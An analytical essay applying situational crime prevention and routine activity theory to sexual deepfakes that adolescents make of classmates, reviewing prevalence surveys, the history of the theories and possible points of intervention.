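# Situational Crime Prevention and Sexual Deepfakes Made by Adolescents of Their Peers

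## Situational crime prevention, routine activity theory and peer-made sexual deepfakes

A peer-made sexual deepfake is a fake nude or sexual image of a real young person that someone of similar age makes with artificial intelligence, without consent. The maker usually takes an ordinary clothed photograph of a classmate, often copied from social media, and runs it through a nudification tool, meaning any app, website, bot or general image model that can turn such a photograph into a fake nude. The image is then sent to a friend, posted in a group chat or passed round the school. The victims are overwhelmingly girls. Under United States federal law, child sexual abuse material (CSAM, sexual imagery of a person under 18) includes images altered to show a real, recognisable child, so a fourteen-year-old who makes such an image has probably committed a federal crime, even if he doesn't know it.

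Scientific American's 2024 column *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It's No Joke* describes how making a fake nude once took photo-editing software, a computer, some skill and a fair amount of time. Deepfake apps made the process quick, free and possible on a phone. A forger then needed only one clothed photograph and a few minutes, and targeting a second victim took little more effort than targeting the first. At one New Jersey high school, boys reportedly targeted more than 30 girls before staff found out.

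Situational crime prevention and routine activity theory, two closely related bodies of criminological theory, can explain how an act becomes common because it has become easy. They can explain the spread of peer-made sexual deepfakes without assuming that teenagers became crueller or more curious about sex in the few years when it happened.

### How crime can rise when motives stay the same

The American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out routine activity theory in 1979. They argued that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same moment. A guardian is anyone whose presence makes the offence less likely, and is seldom a police officer. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) give a neighbour, a doorman and a co-worker as examples, and point out that such people mostly act as guardians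 without meaning to, just by being there.

Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given and looked at the other two elements. American burglary rose sharply between 1960 and 1970. During that decade, more women took paid work and more people lived alone, so more homes were empty during the day. Televisions and other electrical goods also became light enough to carry off. Burglary could therefore rise without any increase in the number of burglars. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. A correlation between two national trends is weak evidence on its own, but the mechanism here is easy to understand.

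Felson and Clarke prefer the word "target" to "victim" because the victim may be absent from the crime, as when a burglar takes a television while its owner is out. In a peer-made deepfake the target is the photograph, and the girl in it need not be present. They list four things that make a target attractive: value, inertia (weight), visibility and access. A classmate's photograph has little value to strangers, but to a boy in her maths class it has a value that a stock picture lacks. It also weighs nothing, and if her account is open to the year group he can see it and copy it.

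Later work added two more elements. Felson proposed the "intimate handler", someone who knows the likely offender well enough to restrain him, which for a teenager usually means a parent. Ronald Clarke proposed "crime facilitators", the tools a particular offence requires, such as cars, credit cards and weapons. Clarke's addition fits deepfakes closely, because only a cheap and easy tool for making them had been missing. Schools already had some curious or spiteful boys and plenty of photographs of classmates, and many teenagers had bedrooms where no adult was watching.

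Monash Lens' *Young people's perspectives must be included in sexualised deepfake prevention* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the technologies are merely tools and the abuse stems partly from misogynistic attitudes, including the view of women as sexual objects. Felson and Clarke would agree that motives matter, but they argue that opportunity has at least as strong a claim to be called a "root cause", because no crime can happen without the physical means to carry it out, while no one has found a trait or an upbringing that every offender shares. Much of this disagreement is about the word "cause", but evidence can settle whether the abuse falls when opportunity shrinks and attitudes stay the same.

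### From runaway boys to situational crime prevention

Clarke (1941–2025) reached similar ideas in a different way. In the 1960s and early 1970s he worked in the research unit of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, where he and his colleagues studied whether correctional treatment reformed young offenders. Mostly it seemed not to, but the research also produced an odd finding about boys who ran away.

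The boys lived in residential training schools, then officially called "approved schools", where courts sent delinquent children. Running away was common. According to Hansard (1971), the record of Parliament, 4,981 boys and 1,240 girls were absent without leave from these schools in England and Wales in 1970, though the count included very short absences and late returns from authorised ones. A 1971 study of absconding by Clarke and his colleague D. N. Martin found that the school a boy was in predicted whether he would run away better than his personality and history did. The surroundings of some schools and the way staff ran them made it easy to leave or gave boys reasons to want to.

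In 2012, Clarke conceded that the study had gone unnoticed and that misbehaviour in an institution was a weak basis for a theory of all crime. That objection matters less for deepfakes, since the study's subjects were adolescents in a school. However, the school was residential and controlled the boys' whole day, while a day school cannot supervise its pupils after they leave.

Clarke also drew on American experiments from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about having cheated, and steal coins from puzzles. Only a few children resisted every temptation. Most were dishonest some of the time, and how well adults supervised them made a large difference. Clarke admits that the stakes were small and the settings artificial. But the children were ordinary, as are most of those described in accounts of deepfake incidents.

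In 1976 Clarke and three Home Office colleagues published the argument as *Crime as Opportunity*. It became situational crime prevention, which Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, defines as measures that target a highly specific kind of crime, change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders. The measures do not depend on improving the offender's character. Clarke also does not draw a hard line between criminals and everyone else, because he thinks anyone has some probability of offending, depending on the circumstances.

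Situational crime prevention assumes that people commit crimes to get something they want, such as money, status, sex or excitement, and that they first weigh, however crudely, the effort and the risks. Clarke and Derek Cornish, who developed this "rational choice perspective" in the 1980s, described an offender who is short of time and information, thinks briefly and mostly about his immediate situation, and neglects remote consequences. Clarke cites interviews in which offenders paid much more attention to the immediate chance of being caught than to the punishment that might follow. A thirteen-year-old with a phone fits this description reasonably well, though he would not fit the economist's model of a careful calculator.

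Situational crime prevention also focuses on specific crimes. Clarke cites a study of one British city where burglars after cash and jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs. Both were committing the same offence in law, but the two kinds of burglary needed different remedies. By the same reasoning, a boy who makes one image to amuse his friends is a separate problem from a boy who makes images to sell or use for blackmail, and a measure that stops the first may do little about the second.

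### Five mechanisms and twenty-five techniques

Clarke listed twelve techniques in 1992, which worked by raising the effort, raising the risk or cutting the reward of offending. By 1997 there were sixteen, including a new group that removes excuses. Richard Wortley, a psychologist, then objected that the scheme assumed somebody already willing to offend. He argued that situations can also create the wish to offend by prompting people, putting them under pressure from others, weakening their scruples or provoking them. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted part of this and added a fifth mechanism, reducing provocation, which brought the total to 25 techniques, five for each mechanism. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scheme to peer-made deepfakes, but they are not evidence that such measures work.

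| Mechanism | The five techniques | An example for peer-made deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools | App stores drop nudification apps, and general image models refuse to undress a photograph of a real person |
| More risk | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | An image service ties each upload to a verified account, so the user knows that someone can trace him |
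| Less reward | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | A messaging service stops the picture before the group chat sees it |
| Less provocation | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Schools and newspapers leave out the name of the tool when they report an incident, so that fewer pupils copy it |
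| Fewer excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | A notice at the moment of upload tells the user that a fake nude of a classmate is a crime |

Some techniques in the scheme have no obvious use here, such as exit screening, which was meant for shops and libraries. Clarke also concedes that the categories overlap. For example, a step that slows an offender down also gives other people longer to notice him.

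The last row needs some care because it comes closest to ordinary moral education. Clarke's example is a sign reading "Shoplifting is stealing". In a shop where people steal a lot, the sign is a situational measure because it reaches people as they decide. On a school notice board, the same sign is meant to change its readers' character, which is a different approach with a different track record. The theory therefore covers a warning on the upload screen but not a school assembly on consent. The warning is aimed at what criminologists call neutralisations, the excuses that let people do what they otherwise think wrong. The likely ones in this case are "It's a joke" and "it isn't real". The second fits Wortley's list of moral distortions, among the excuses that play down the harm.

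Cornish and Clarke doubted that the softer techniques work on all offenders, whom they sorted into three rough types. The predatory offender arrives ready to act and responds mainly to effort, risk and reward. The mundane offender has scruples and is only provisionally ready to offend, so a cue in the situation can sway him either way. The provoked offender acts only because something sets him off. Rules, reminders and the removal of provocations should work on the mundane and provoked types but hardly at all on the predatory type, which Cornish and Clarke thought responsible for much of the crime that matters most. They described the typical subject of these newer techniques as a beginner who is inexperienced, ambivalent, easily influenced and full of excuses.

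They meant that as a limitation, but it is a fairly accurate description of many adolescents who make a fake nude of a classmate. If it holds, small obstacles and well-timed warnings should reduce this abuse more than they reduce burglary. This prediction could easily be wrong, because some of these boys plan ahead, have many victims, and would tap through a warning.

### Gas and the suicide rate

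The best-known test of the opportunity idea concerns suicide, which is no longer a crime in Britain and seems unlikely to depend on convenience. In the late 1950s, about half the people who died by suicide in England and Wales used domestic gas, which was made from coal and contained a lot of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s the industry began making gas from oil, which contained less carbon monoxide, and then switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains none. It did this to save money, not to prevent suicide, so the change was close to a natural experiment.

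The first two columns of figures below come from Felson and Clarke. The third is the difference between them.

| Year | All suicides, England and Wales | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1972 | 3,770 | 197 | 3,573 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Between 1963 and 1975 the yearly total of suicides fell by 35%, while suicide was rising in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, concluded that blocking an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act, and that people do not simply turn to another method. Clarke adds that gas suicides fell year by year in step with the gas's carbon monoxide content. He and Felson's explanation is that gas was already in most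 homes, while the alternatives were more painful, more frightening or took preparation.

The estimate of how many people switched methods depends on the starting year. From 1963 to 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 a year and suicides by other methods rose by 324, so at most about one in seven of the prevented deaths can have been replaced by suicides using other methods. Counting from 1958, the figure is nearly two in five. Most of that extra rise came before 1963, though, when gas suicides had barely begun to fall, so it is hard to attribute to people switching methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, examined the rates for 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. He thought a simple causal link with the gas supply was likely, but he also found that suicide by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups, and that in certain groups the two trends seemed to compensate for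 each other.

The change of gas seemed to reduce suicide less in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, a later note with the same main title as the 1976 report, attributed this to a coincidental rise in other methods. They may be right, but they also needed that explanation to support their theory, and national totals cannot rule out that people switched from gas to other methods. It seems reasonable to conclude that in England and Wales some people switched but most of the fall in gas suicides was a real reduction in suicide.

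The same reasoning may apply to deepfakes. People use a means that is close at hand and needs no planning far more than a slightly awkward one, even when their motive is strong, and teenage curiosity or spite is presumably a weaker motive than despair. One large difference is that the gas changed in practically every home and nobody could easily get the old kind elsewhere, whereas taking down one nudification tool leaves the others up. Criminologists study how many users then switch to another tool, which they call displacement.

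### A theory of places, applied online

Routine activity theory explains crime by offenders and targets meeting in the same place at the same time. It grew out of the study of where people are at different hours, which criminologists can map. Houses are empty on weekday mornings, for example, and crowds leave pubs at closing time. Yar (2005) asked whether the theory applies to the internet, where there seems to be no particular place or time for offenders and targets to meet, because every site is about as near as every other and somebody is always awake. Yar thought that some of the theory's concepts apply online, but that the differences between the two settings limit its use.

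The usual reply is that a network can serve as a place. John Eck and Clarke suggested this in 2003 for crimes committed by post or telephone, where offender and victim need only be on the same system. Later writers speak of "cyber places", digital settings such as a site or a chat group where people interact and where offending forms patterns much as it does on a street corner. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, a 2019 review, takes a middle position, describing the internet as an environment rooted in the real world but free of its limits of space and time. *Environmental Criminology and Cybercrime* (2020) returns to Peter Grabosky's 2001 point that the internet may leave people's motives unchanged and still transform their opportunities and guardians' capacity to intervene.

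Time is the harder part of the objection. A girl can post a photograph in March and someone can use it in November, so the offender and target never have to be present at the same time. The platform keeps the target within reach until an offender appears. Guardianship can also be continuous because a detection system, unlike a shopkeeper, can check every upload at any hour, if the company that runs the platform chooses to install one.

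The introduction of Caller-ID suggests that changing the situation can reduce a sexual offence committed at a distance. Obscene callers are not in the same place as the people they ring and are connected to them only by a phone line. When New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which shows the number of the person calling, obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25%, according to Clarke. Callers had lost their anonymity, though their desires had presumably not changed. The figure combines obscene and annoying calls, so the effect on obscene calls alone is uncertain.

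The idea of an internet without places fits peer-made deepfakes poorly. The boy who makes one usually attends the same school as the girl he targets. He picks her because he knows her, and the friends he hopes to impress are in the same classrooms, as are the people most likely to hear about it and tell an adult. Yar's doubt applies most strongly to the few minutes he spends using the tool, which he can do alone at home at any hour. Before and after that, the school provides a physical place, a timetable and many potential guardians.

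## How many adolescents make these images, and how they reach the tools

If opportunity explains much of this abuse, most of the young people who make the images should be ordinary pupils who found an easy tool through services they already used, planned little and did it once or twice. News reports can't show whether this is true, because they cover only incidents that become public. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities where people make sexual fakes, puts the number of schools with reported cases since 2023 at nearly 90, across 28 countries. If those were all the cases, the abuse would be rare. Anonymous surveys suggest it is much more common, but their estimates of the share of young people who have made an AI nude range from 2% to 55%.

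### Four surveys and what they counted

Three of the surveys are American. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, published *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Common Sense Media, which advises families about media and technology, published *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, published *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) in *PLOS One*. *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* (2025) describes the fourth survey, by far the largest, which comes from Palacký University in the Czech Republic.

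| Survey | Respondents | What a "yes" meant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, autumn 2024 | Had made a deepfake nude of someone else, of any age | 2% (1% of those aged 13 to 17) |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, late 2025 | Had made any AI nude or sexual content, of anyone, real or fictional | 8% (11% of boys, 4% of girls) |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, January 2025 | Had used a nudification tool to make a nude image of themselves | 55% |
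| *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* | 27,336 Czech primary and secondary pupils, 2024 | Had made a "deep nude" photo with AI | 2.77% |

Thorn asked the narrowest question. After defining a deepfake nude as a realistic nude picture or video of a real person, made with technology, it asked, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" That excludes pictures of oneself and of invented people, but it still covers more than deepfakes of peers. Of the 24 people who said yes, 62% had depicted an adult and 36% a minor (they could choose both). So about nine of the 1,200 respondents, or roughly 0.7%, admitted to making a nude image of someone under 18, and some of the nine may have been 18 or older when they did it.

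Common Sense Media asked "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" Its definition covered anything from a fake nude to a picture of someone in revealing clothes, and the subject could be a classmate, a film star, a cartoon character or the teenager who made it. Among the 231 respondents who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51% said it showed fictional characters, 36% peers, friends or other people they knew, and 22% themselves. These answers combine images respondents made with images made by people they knew, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the 8% had depicted a classmate.

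Another answer in the same twelve-minute survey shows how much the results depend on wording. When Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers who had seen AI sexual content how they had come across it, 3% chose the option that they had made it themselves. That is between 1% and 2% of the whole sample, about a sixth of the 8% found by the direct question. Perhaps teenagers don't think of making a picture as a way of coming across one.

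### Where the 55% comes from

Steel's results section reports that 55.3% of participants had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves. A George Mason University poster about the study, *Prevalence of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents*, describes the figure the same way. The abstract gives it as the share who had created at least one image with such a tool, which is easy to misread as more than half of American teenagers making nude images of their classmates. Adolescents who use these tools on their own photographs may still be breaking federal law, but they aren't making images of their peers.

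Images of oneself explain part of the gap between the surveys, but not most of it. Common Sense Media also counted them and found 8%. Steel's figures are also far higher on a question that doesn't involve self-images. In his survey, 36% said someone had made a nude AI image of them without their consent, compared with 6% of the teenagers Thorn had asked much the same question three months earlier. Steel also cites a meta-analysis of ordinary sexting in which 14.8% of young people had sent a sexual image. It would be strange if nearly four times as many had made a fake nude of themselves when, according to Thorn, only 31% of teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes".

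The way Steel found his participants probably explains some of the rest. The survey company Qualtrics drew them from a panel of families who had signed up for surveys. It showed the consent form, with a copy of the questions, to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed. As Steel points out, parents who are happy for a thirteen-year-old to answer questions about nudification tools may well differ from those who aren't. If none of the other parents' children had ever used such a tool on themselves, the 55% in Steel's sample would come to about 6% of the whole group. That is an extreme assumption, since many parents presumably just ignored the form.

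Two other details make me-too clicking or careless answering hard to rule out. Of the 936 children who agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, although the panel was meant to supply only that age group, so the right person may not always have been answering. A fifth of the final sample answered with a parent present. One would expect at least some of these teenagers to hold back, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of teenagers who were alone.

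The answer scale may also have raised the reported rate. Steel offered five options, from "I have never done this" to doing it on a regular basis. He worded them to make embarrassing answers easier to give, which is a sensible aim, but he counted four of the five as a yes.

### Errors in the low figures

The lower estimates have problems too, and could be too low or too high. Thorn and Common Sense Media also reached minors through their parents, and in the second survey the parent handed over the device. Some teenagers who had made an image of a classmate will not have admitted to a crime on a parent's device. But a few teenagers in any survey give false answers for fun, and when a behaviour is rare, a few false answers are enough to distort the estimate. If one in a hundred of Thorn's respondents falsely reported making an image, half of the 24 who reported making one never did.

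Common Sense Media calls its sample nationally representative, meaning that its pollster weighted the answers to match the census on age, sex, race and region. The teenagers came from opt-in panels and received five dollars each. Weighting corrects for having too many girls or too few Southerners, but it can't correct for other ways in which families that join survey panels may differ from families that don't.

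The Czech survey had about 750 makers to Thorn's 24, so chance has little effect on its estimate. Boys were 3.56 times more likely than girls to have made a deep nude. If half the sample were boys, roughly 4% of boys and 1% of girls had made one. Differences by age and type of school were negligible. E-Bezpečí's *Čeští žáci v online světě 2025* reports that the university sent teachers an online questionnaire for the 2025 edition, which reaches whole classes and avoids the panel problem. But pupils answering in class may worry about who can see their screens. The published summary describes deep nudes as images made without the consent of the person shown, so the 2.77% figure is probably closer to Thorn's measure than to Common Sense Media's, though it may still include pictures of celebrities.

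### Choosing a figure

No survey has measured how many people under 18 have made a nude image of someone about their own age without consent. Surveys by Thorn and the Czech researchers come closest, and together they suggest roughly 1% to 3% for nude images of real people, with a smaller share for images of peers. At 1%, a secondary school of 1,000 pupils would have about ten who had made one. That rate is very hard to reconcile with known cases at only 90 schools worldwide unless most cases never come to light.

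The 8% from Common Sense Media is better evidence for a different claim, that a fair number of teenagers have already used AI to make sexual pictures of some kind and so know how to do it. Steel's 55% should not be used for either claim. It is some evidence that some people use these tools on themselves, and Thorn's survey adds a little support, since 7% of respondents knew someone who had made a deepfake nude of themselves while under 18.

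Surveys can ask teenagers about people they know, so that no one has to confess, and the two American non-profits got similar figures. In Thorn's survey, 7% personally knew someone who had made a deepfake nude of another minor. In Common Sense Media's, about 6% (36% of the 231) had either made AI sexual content of a friend, peer or other acquaintance or knew someone who had. Such figures exceed the share of teenagers who make the images, because many classmates can know the same boy.

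Counts of victims mislead in a similar way, since one boy can depict many girls, and since adults and strangers make these images too. Still, people often quote such counts as if they measured how many teenagers offend:

- UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a United Nations explainer, passes on UNICEF's estimate that in some countries one child per classroom is affected.
- *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a Spanish survey in which one in five young people said that someone had made AI nudes of them before they turned 18.
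- Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, found that four children in every class of thirty had "some experience" of nude deepfakes, which is a much looser test than having been depicted in one.
- In the Czech survey of 2025, which had more than 42,000 respondents according to BB.LV's *Online Traps* (2026), a little over 7% said that someone had used AI to undress a photograph of them. The figure appears in a list of kinds of online aggression on which 62% of girls reported verbal abuse, so it may describe only pupils who had suffered some aggression already.

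### How they reached the tools

Thorn asked its 24 makers how they had learned about the websites or apps they used. Social media was the most common answer (71%), followed by search engines (53%), and 25% had received a direct link from someone. Most (70%) said they had downloaded the tool from their phone's app store, while 30% had not needed to download anything.

These percentages describe about two dozen people, and Thorn treats them as a rough guide. Even with random sampling, a group that small could produce a result of 70% when the true figure was anywhere from half to 85%. Some respondents also named ordinary photo editors and photo-sharing services when asked what they had used, so the tool was not always a nudification app. But the makers' answers fit the opportunity account. Nobody in this group needed technical skill or a contact in a criminal network. They used services that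 most teenagers already have on their phones, where a nudification tool appeared alongside games and photo filters.

Age limits on those services seem to be a weak barrier. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), nearly half of the minors surveyed had used a platform, site or app before they reached its minimum age. Teenagers in Common Sense Media's study also said there were no obstacles to making such images. A 17-year-old boy described "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". A 16-year-old boy in a focus group contrasted this with websites that ask users to verify their identity, but he was only guessing that the image tools don't.

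Teenagers can only use an opportunity they know about, and fewer than a third of those Thorn surveyed in autumn 2024 had heard of deepfake nudes by that name. By late 2025, 44% of Common Sense Media's respondents had seen sexual content that they believed AI had made. Of those, 79% had come across some by accident, typically in a social media feed, among other material on a website, or while playing a mobile game. Seeing such a picture is different from seeing an advertisement for the tool that made it, but it still gives the idea to someone who wasn't thinking about it, which is the kind of prompting Wortley had in mind.

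### How much planning

The surveys did not cover how long makers had thought about it beforehand, how many tools they tried or whether they paid, so the evidence on planning is indirect. The reasons makers gave Thorn included curiosity and a dare, which don't suggest much preparation, and revenge on a bully, which might. Steel concluded from the frequencies his respondents reported that most use was exploratory and not habitual, as the opportunity account predicts. His headline figure is doubtful, but that is less of a problem for this finding, because careless answers would tend to be spread across the whole scale and make regular use look more common than it is.

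Low prevalence can also count against the opportunity account. Almost every teenager has a phone and can get a classmate's photograph, so if ease alone were enough, far more than 1% to 3% would have made these images. Most evidently don't want to, think it wrong, or fear getting caught, and some haven't found out how. Routine activity theory can allow for this, because it always required a likely offender as well as a target, but it means that the people influenced by the tools were a minority already open to the idea. The size of that minority is unknown, as is the share of it that has yet to act.

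### Where the images go

Of Thorn's 24 makers, 65% had shared an image with someone, 27% had never shared one and 8% preferred not to say. Sharing mostly stayed among people they knew:

| Shared with | Share of the 24 makers |
|---|---|
| Friends or others at their school | 30% |
| People they knew only online | 29% |
| The person in the picture | 26% |
| Friends at other schools | 17% |
| Strangers, for example by posting to a website | 7% |

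The 27% who kept the picture to themselves matter for prevention because teachers and classmates can't act on an image they haven't seen, and the girl in it may never learn that it exists. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that the tools turn what might have stayed a private fantasy about a peer into something tangible that can leak. That fits this group well, since some of them would presumably have only imagined much the same thing before the tools existed, although no one has shown this.

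Common Sense Media asked the 341 respondents who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, which channels people used. Disappearing social media stories were the most common (55%), followed by private group chats (48%) and one-to-one messages (45%), and 37% said the content had come up in person at school. Only 44% of this group said that the content showed themselves or people they knew, so some of the shared content will have shown cartoon characters or celebrities. The pattern still makes moderation difficult, because the most common channels are private or delete their contents within a day or so.

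More people also seem to share these images than make them. In the same survey, 22% of teenagers knew someone who had shared AI sexual content and 13% knew someone who had made it. Thorn found a smaller difference, with 10% knowing someone who had reshared a deepfake nude of a minor and 7% knowing someone who had made one. Many who share an image have therefore never used a nudification tool, and a measure aimed only at the tools could stop them only by preventing the images from being made.

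### Beliefs about harm and the law

The excuse that the picture "isn't real" has little support among teenagers. In Thorn's survey, 84% of respondents thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, 7% thought it depended, and 9% thought they did no harm. Among the 102 people in that last group, the most common reason was that the image is fake, which 28% gave. Girls aged 13 and 14 were the most likely to see harm (90%, compared with 82% of boys the same age).

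Thorn then asked those who saw no harm, or saw it only sometimes, what would change their minds. The most common answer, from 40%, was people believing the image is real. Another 29% chose the image reaching people the victim knows offline. So some of them think the harm begins only when others see the image, and a boy who believes that can excuse making one in private.

Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had seen AI sexual content whether it is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt"; 23% agreed and 52% disagreed. However, 82% thought it should be illegal to make such content of someone without permission. The statement about harm does not specify who is pictured, so a teenager thinking of cartoons could agree with it and still support making nonconsensual images illegal.

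Thorn asked whether someone under 18 may legally make a deepfake nude of another minor. Among teenagers, 20% thought it was legal, 78% thought it was illegal and 2% said it depended. Slightly more, 24%, thought it was legal to make such images of oneself. Steel points out that federal law makes no exception for images that young people make consensually, though prosecutors often choose not to charge them.

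Most teenagers already know that these images are harmful and illegal, so a warning can't teach them that, though it might remind them at the right moment. About one in five mistakenly thinks the images are legal, which a notice could correct. Neither survey reports what the makers themselves believed, which matters most. If the makers come mainly from the fifth who think the images are legal, information would help a lot. But they might equally know the law as well as everyone else and make the images anyway.

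### The people who gave up

Surveys of makers leave out adolescents who were deterred, a serious limitation for opportunity theory. All 24 makers in Thorn's group had succeeded. No survey has counted the pupils who had the idea but gave up because they couldn't find a tool, the app charged money, or a general image model blocked the request. Nor does anyone know how many of the successful makers would have stopped at such an obstacle. Although 70% got their tool from an app store, closing the app stores to these tools might not cut the number of images by 70%. The drop could be smaller, since 53% had also used a search engine and might have found a website instead, or larger, if some of those who used a website had got the idea from an app.

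The surveys don't show a trend, because they asked different questions. Common Sense Media's 8% in 2025 is four times Thorn's 2% in 2024, but its question covered far more kinds of picture. In Thorn's 2023 survey, 11% of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 believed friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. A year later, 7% of an older group said they personally knew someone who had. These figures don't show a fall, because it is easier to believe that classmates do something than to know a particular person who has done it.

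Better survey questions would close some of the gap. A survey could ask all teenagers, including the great majority who have made no such images, whether they know of a tool, whether they have ever looked for one, and what stopped them. It could also ask makers what they would have done if the first tool had cost ten dollars. Answers about what they would have done deserve limited trust, though, because people predict their own behaviour badly. In Thorn's data, 62% of those who had never been depicted thought they would tell a parent or trusted family member, but 34% of victims had done so.

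## What the theories predict at each step of an incident

Nobody has counted the pupils who gave up on making a sexual deepfake, but researchers can list the points at which they might have done so. Criminologists call such a list a crime script. The term comes from psychology, where a script is the standard sequence of actions people follow to reach a goal, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. Derek Cornish applied the idea to crime in 1994 so that people working on prevention could examine everything an offender does before, during and after an offence.

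The nearest existing model is *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, which used New Zealand court records of 18 adults, 17 of them men, who had misused intimate images of current or former partners. It divides each offence into eight stages and suggests where someone could intervene. Most of the offenders had real intimate pictures from the relationship, and many made threats, which gave the victim some warning. A boy who makes a fake nude needs neither a relationship nor a private picture, and the girl may not find out until other people have seen it.

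Committed offenders follow a longer script than a pupil who makes one picture out of curiosity. *Child sexual abuse material on the darknet*, which draws on interviews with online investigators, describes set-up, completion and continuation phases on the hidden part of the internet. The pupil skips most of the set-up and may never reach the continuation phase.

### Eight steps

The script below is a reconstruction from the two theories and from what makers have told surveys.

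| Step | What it costs him | Who might stop him | A measure that could act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a photograph | Seconds, if he can see the girl's account | The girl, through her settings; the platform | Accounts for under-18s start out private |
| Have the idea | Nothing; a friend or an advertisement supplies it | Friends, parents, services that carry advertising | Social networks refuse advertisements for nudification tools |
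| Find a tool | A search, or a question to a friend | Search engines, app stores, forum moderators | Search engines drop such tools from their results |
| Pass its checks | Often a tick in a box, sometimes a payment | The tool's owner, payment companies | Image services verify who their users are |
| Make the image | A few minutes, and any guilt he feels | Usually nobody in the room; the service's own filter | A warning appears before he uploads the photograph |
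| Keep it or show it | The risk that a friend objects or tells someone | The friend; the messaging service | The service checks for nude images before it sends them |
| See it spread | Nothing more, since others do the forwarding | Everyone who receives it; moderators | Platforms limit forwarding and remove copies quickly |
| Be found out, or not | Shame, trouble at school, perhaps the police | Pupils, parents and teachers who report it | Schools offer a trusted way to report and respond fast |

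The order of these steps can vary, since the adolescent may have had the photograph on his phone for months before anything gave him the idea of making a fake. In Almendralejo, Spain, according to AIthropology Lab's *A profile picture was all it took* (2026), minors took girls' faces from social media profiles and shared the fakes in two WhatsApp groups before a group of mothers reported them.

The potential guardians are mostly companies while he is looking for a tool and using it, because he can do both alone. A school can therefore do little at these steps. Once he shows the picture to someone, the potential guardians are mostly other pupils, and an app store can do nothing.

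The owner of a nudification tool, one of the guardians in the table, is a poor one because the business depends on the users the owner could turn away. Maras and Logie (2024), in *Countering the Complex, Multifaceted Nature of Nude and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, point out that some of these apps openly advertise that they undress women. Guardianship then has to come from the firms the tool depends on, such as the search engine and the app store, or from the state. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. The offence acts on supply, before any pupil starts searching for a tool.

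Other people also help him find a tool. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (October 2026) reports that Kevin Butler and his team are investigating how internet forums spread the knowledge and resources behind these images. The moderators of forums that do this are also possible guardians.

### Where criminologists have already used these ideas

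Maras and Logie published their article in *Crime Science*, a journal close to the situational tradition. They mention neither situational crime prevention nor routine activity theory, but many of their proposals would fit Clarke's scheme. They want search engines to rank sexual deepfakes and the tools for making them lower in results, as search engines have done with websites that publish police mugshots. They want app stores and cloud services to make deepfake software put a watermark and an identifying code on everything it produces. Platforms would check each upload against a shared database of those codes, and would require consent from the person shown before accepting a nude image. Platforms would be legally liable if they failed to remove what got through.

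Maras and Logie acknowledge that content removed from one site can reappear on another, and that a watermark works only if the software's makers agree to add it, which many developers of open-source tools will not. The British National Crime Agency asks parents to review privacy settings and think about who can see pictures of their children, which is a form of target hardening. Maras and Logie object to campaigns that warn people against posting photographs because, they argue, the victims are not the problem. Situational crime prevention has no built-in answer to this objection, because it puts the effectiveness of a measure ahead of the question of who should carry the burden.

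Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, explicitly apply routine activity theory. They collected 134 Reddit posts, written between 2017 and 2025, that each described a specific case of deepfake pornography, and analysed 269 comments from seven threads. Bystanders wrote 45.5% of the posts, victims 32.1% and perpetrators 22.4%. The perpetrator was a current or former friend or acquaintance of the victim in half the cases and a stranger in 27.6%.

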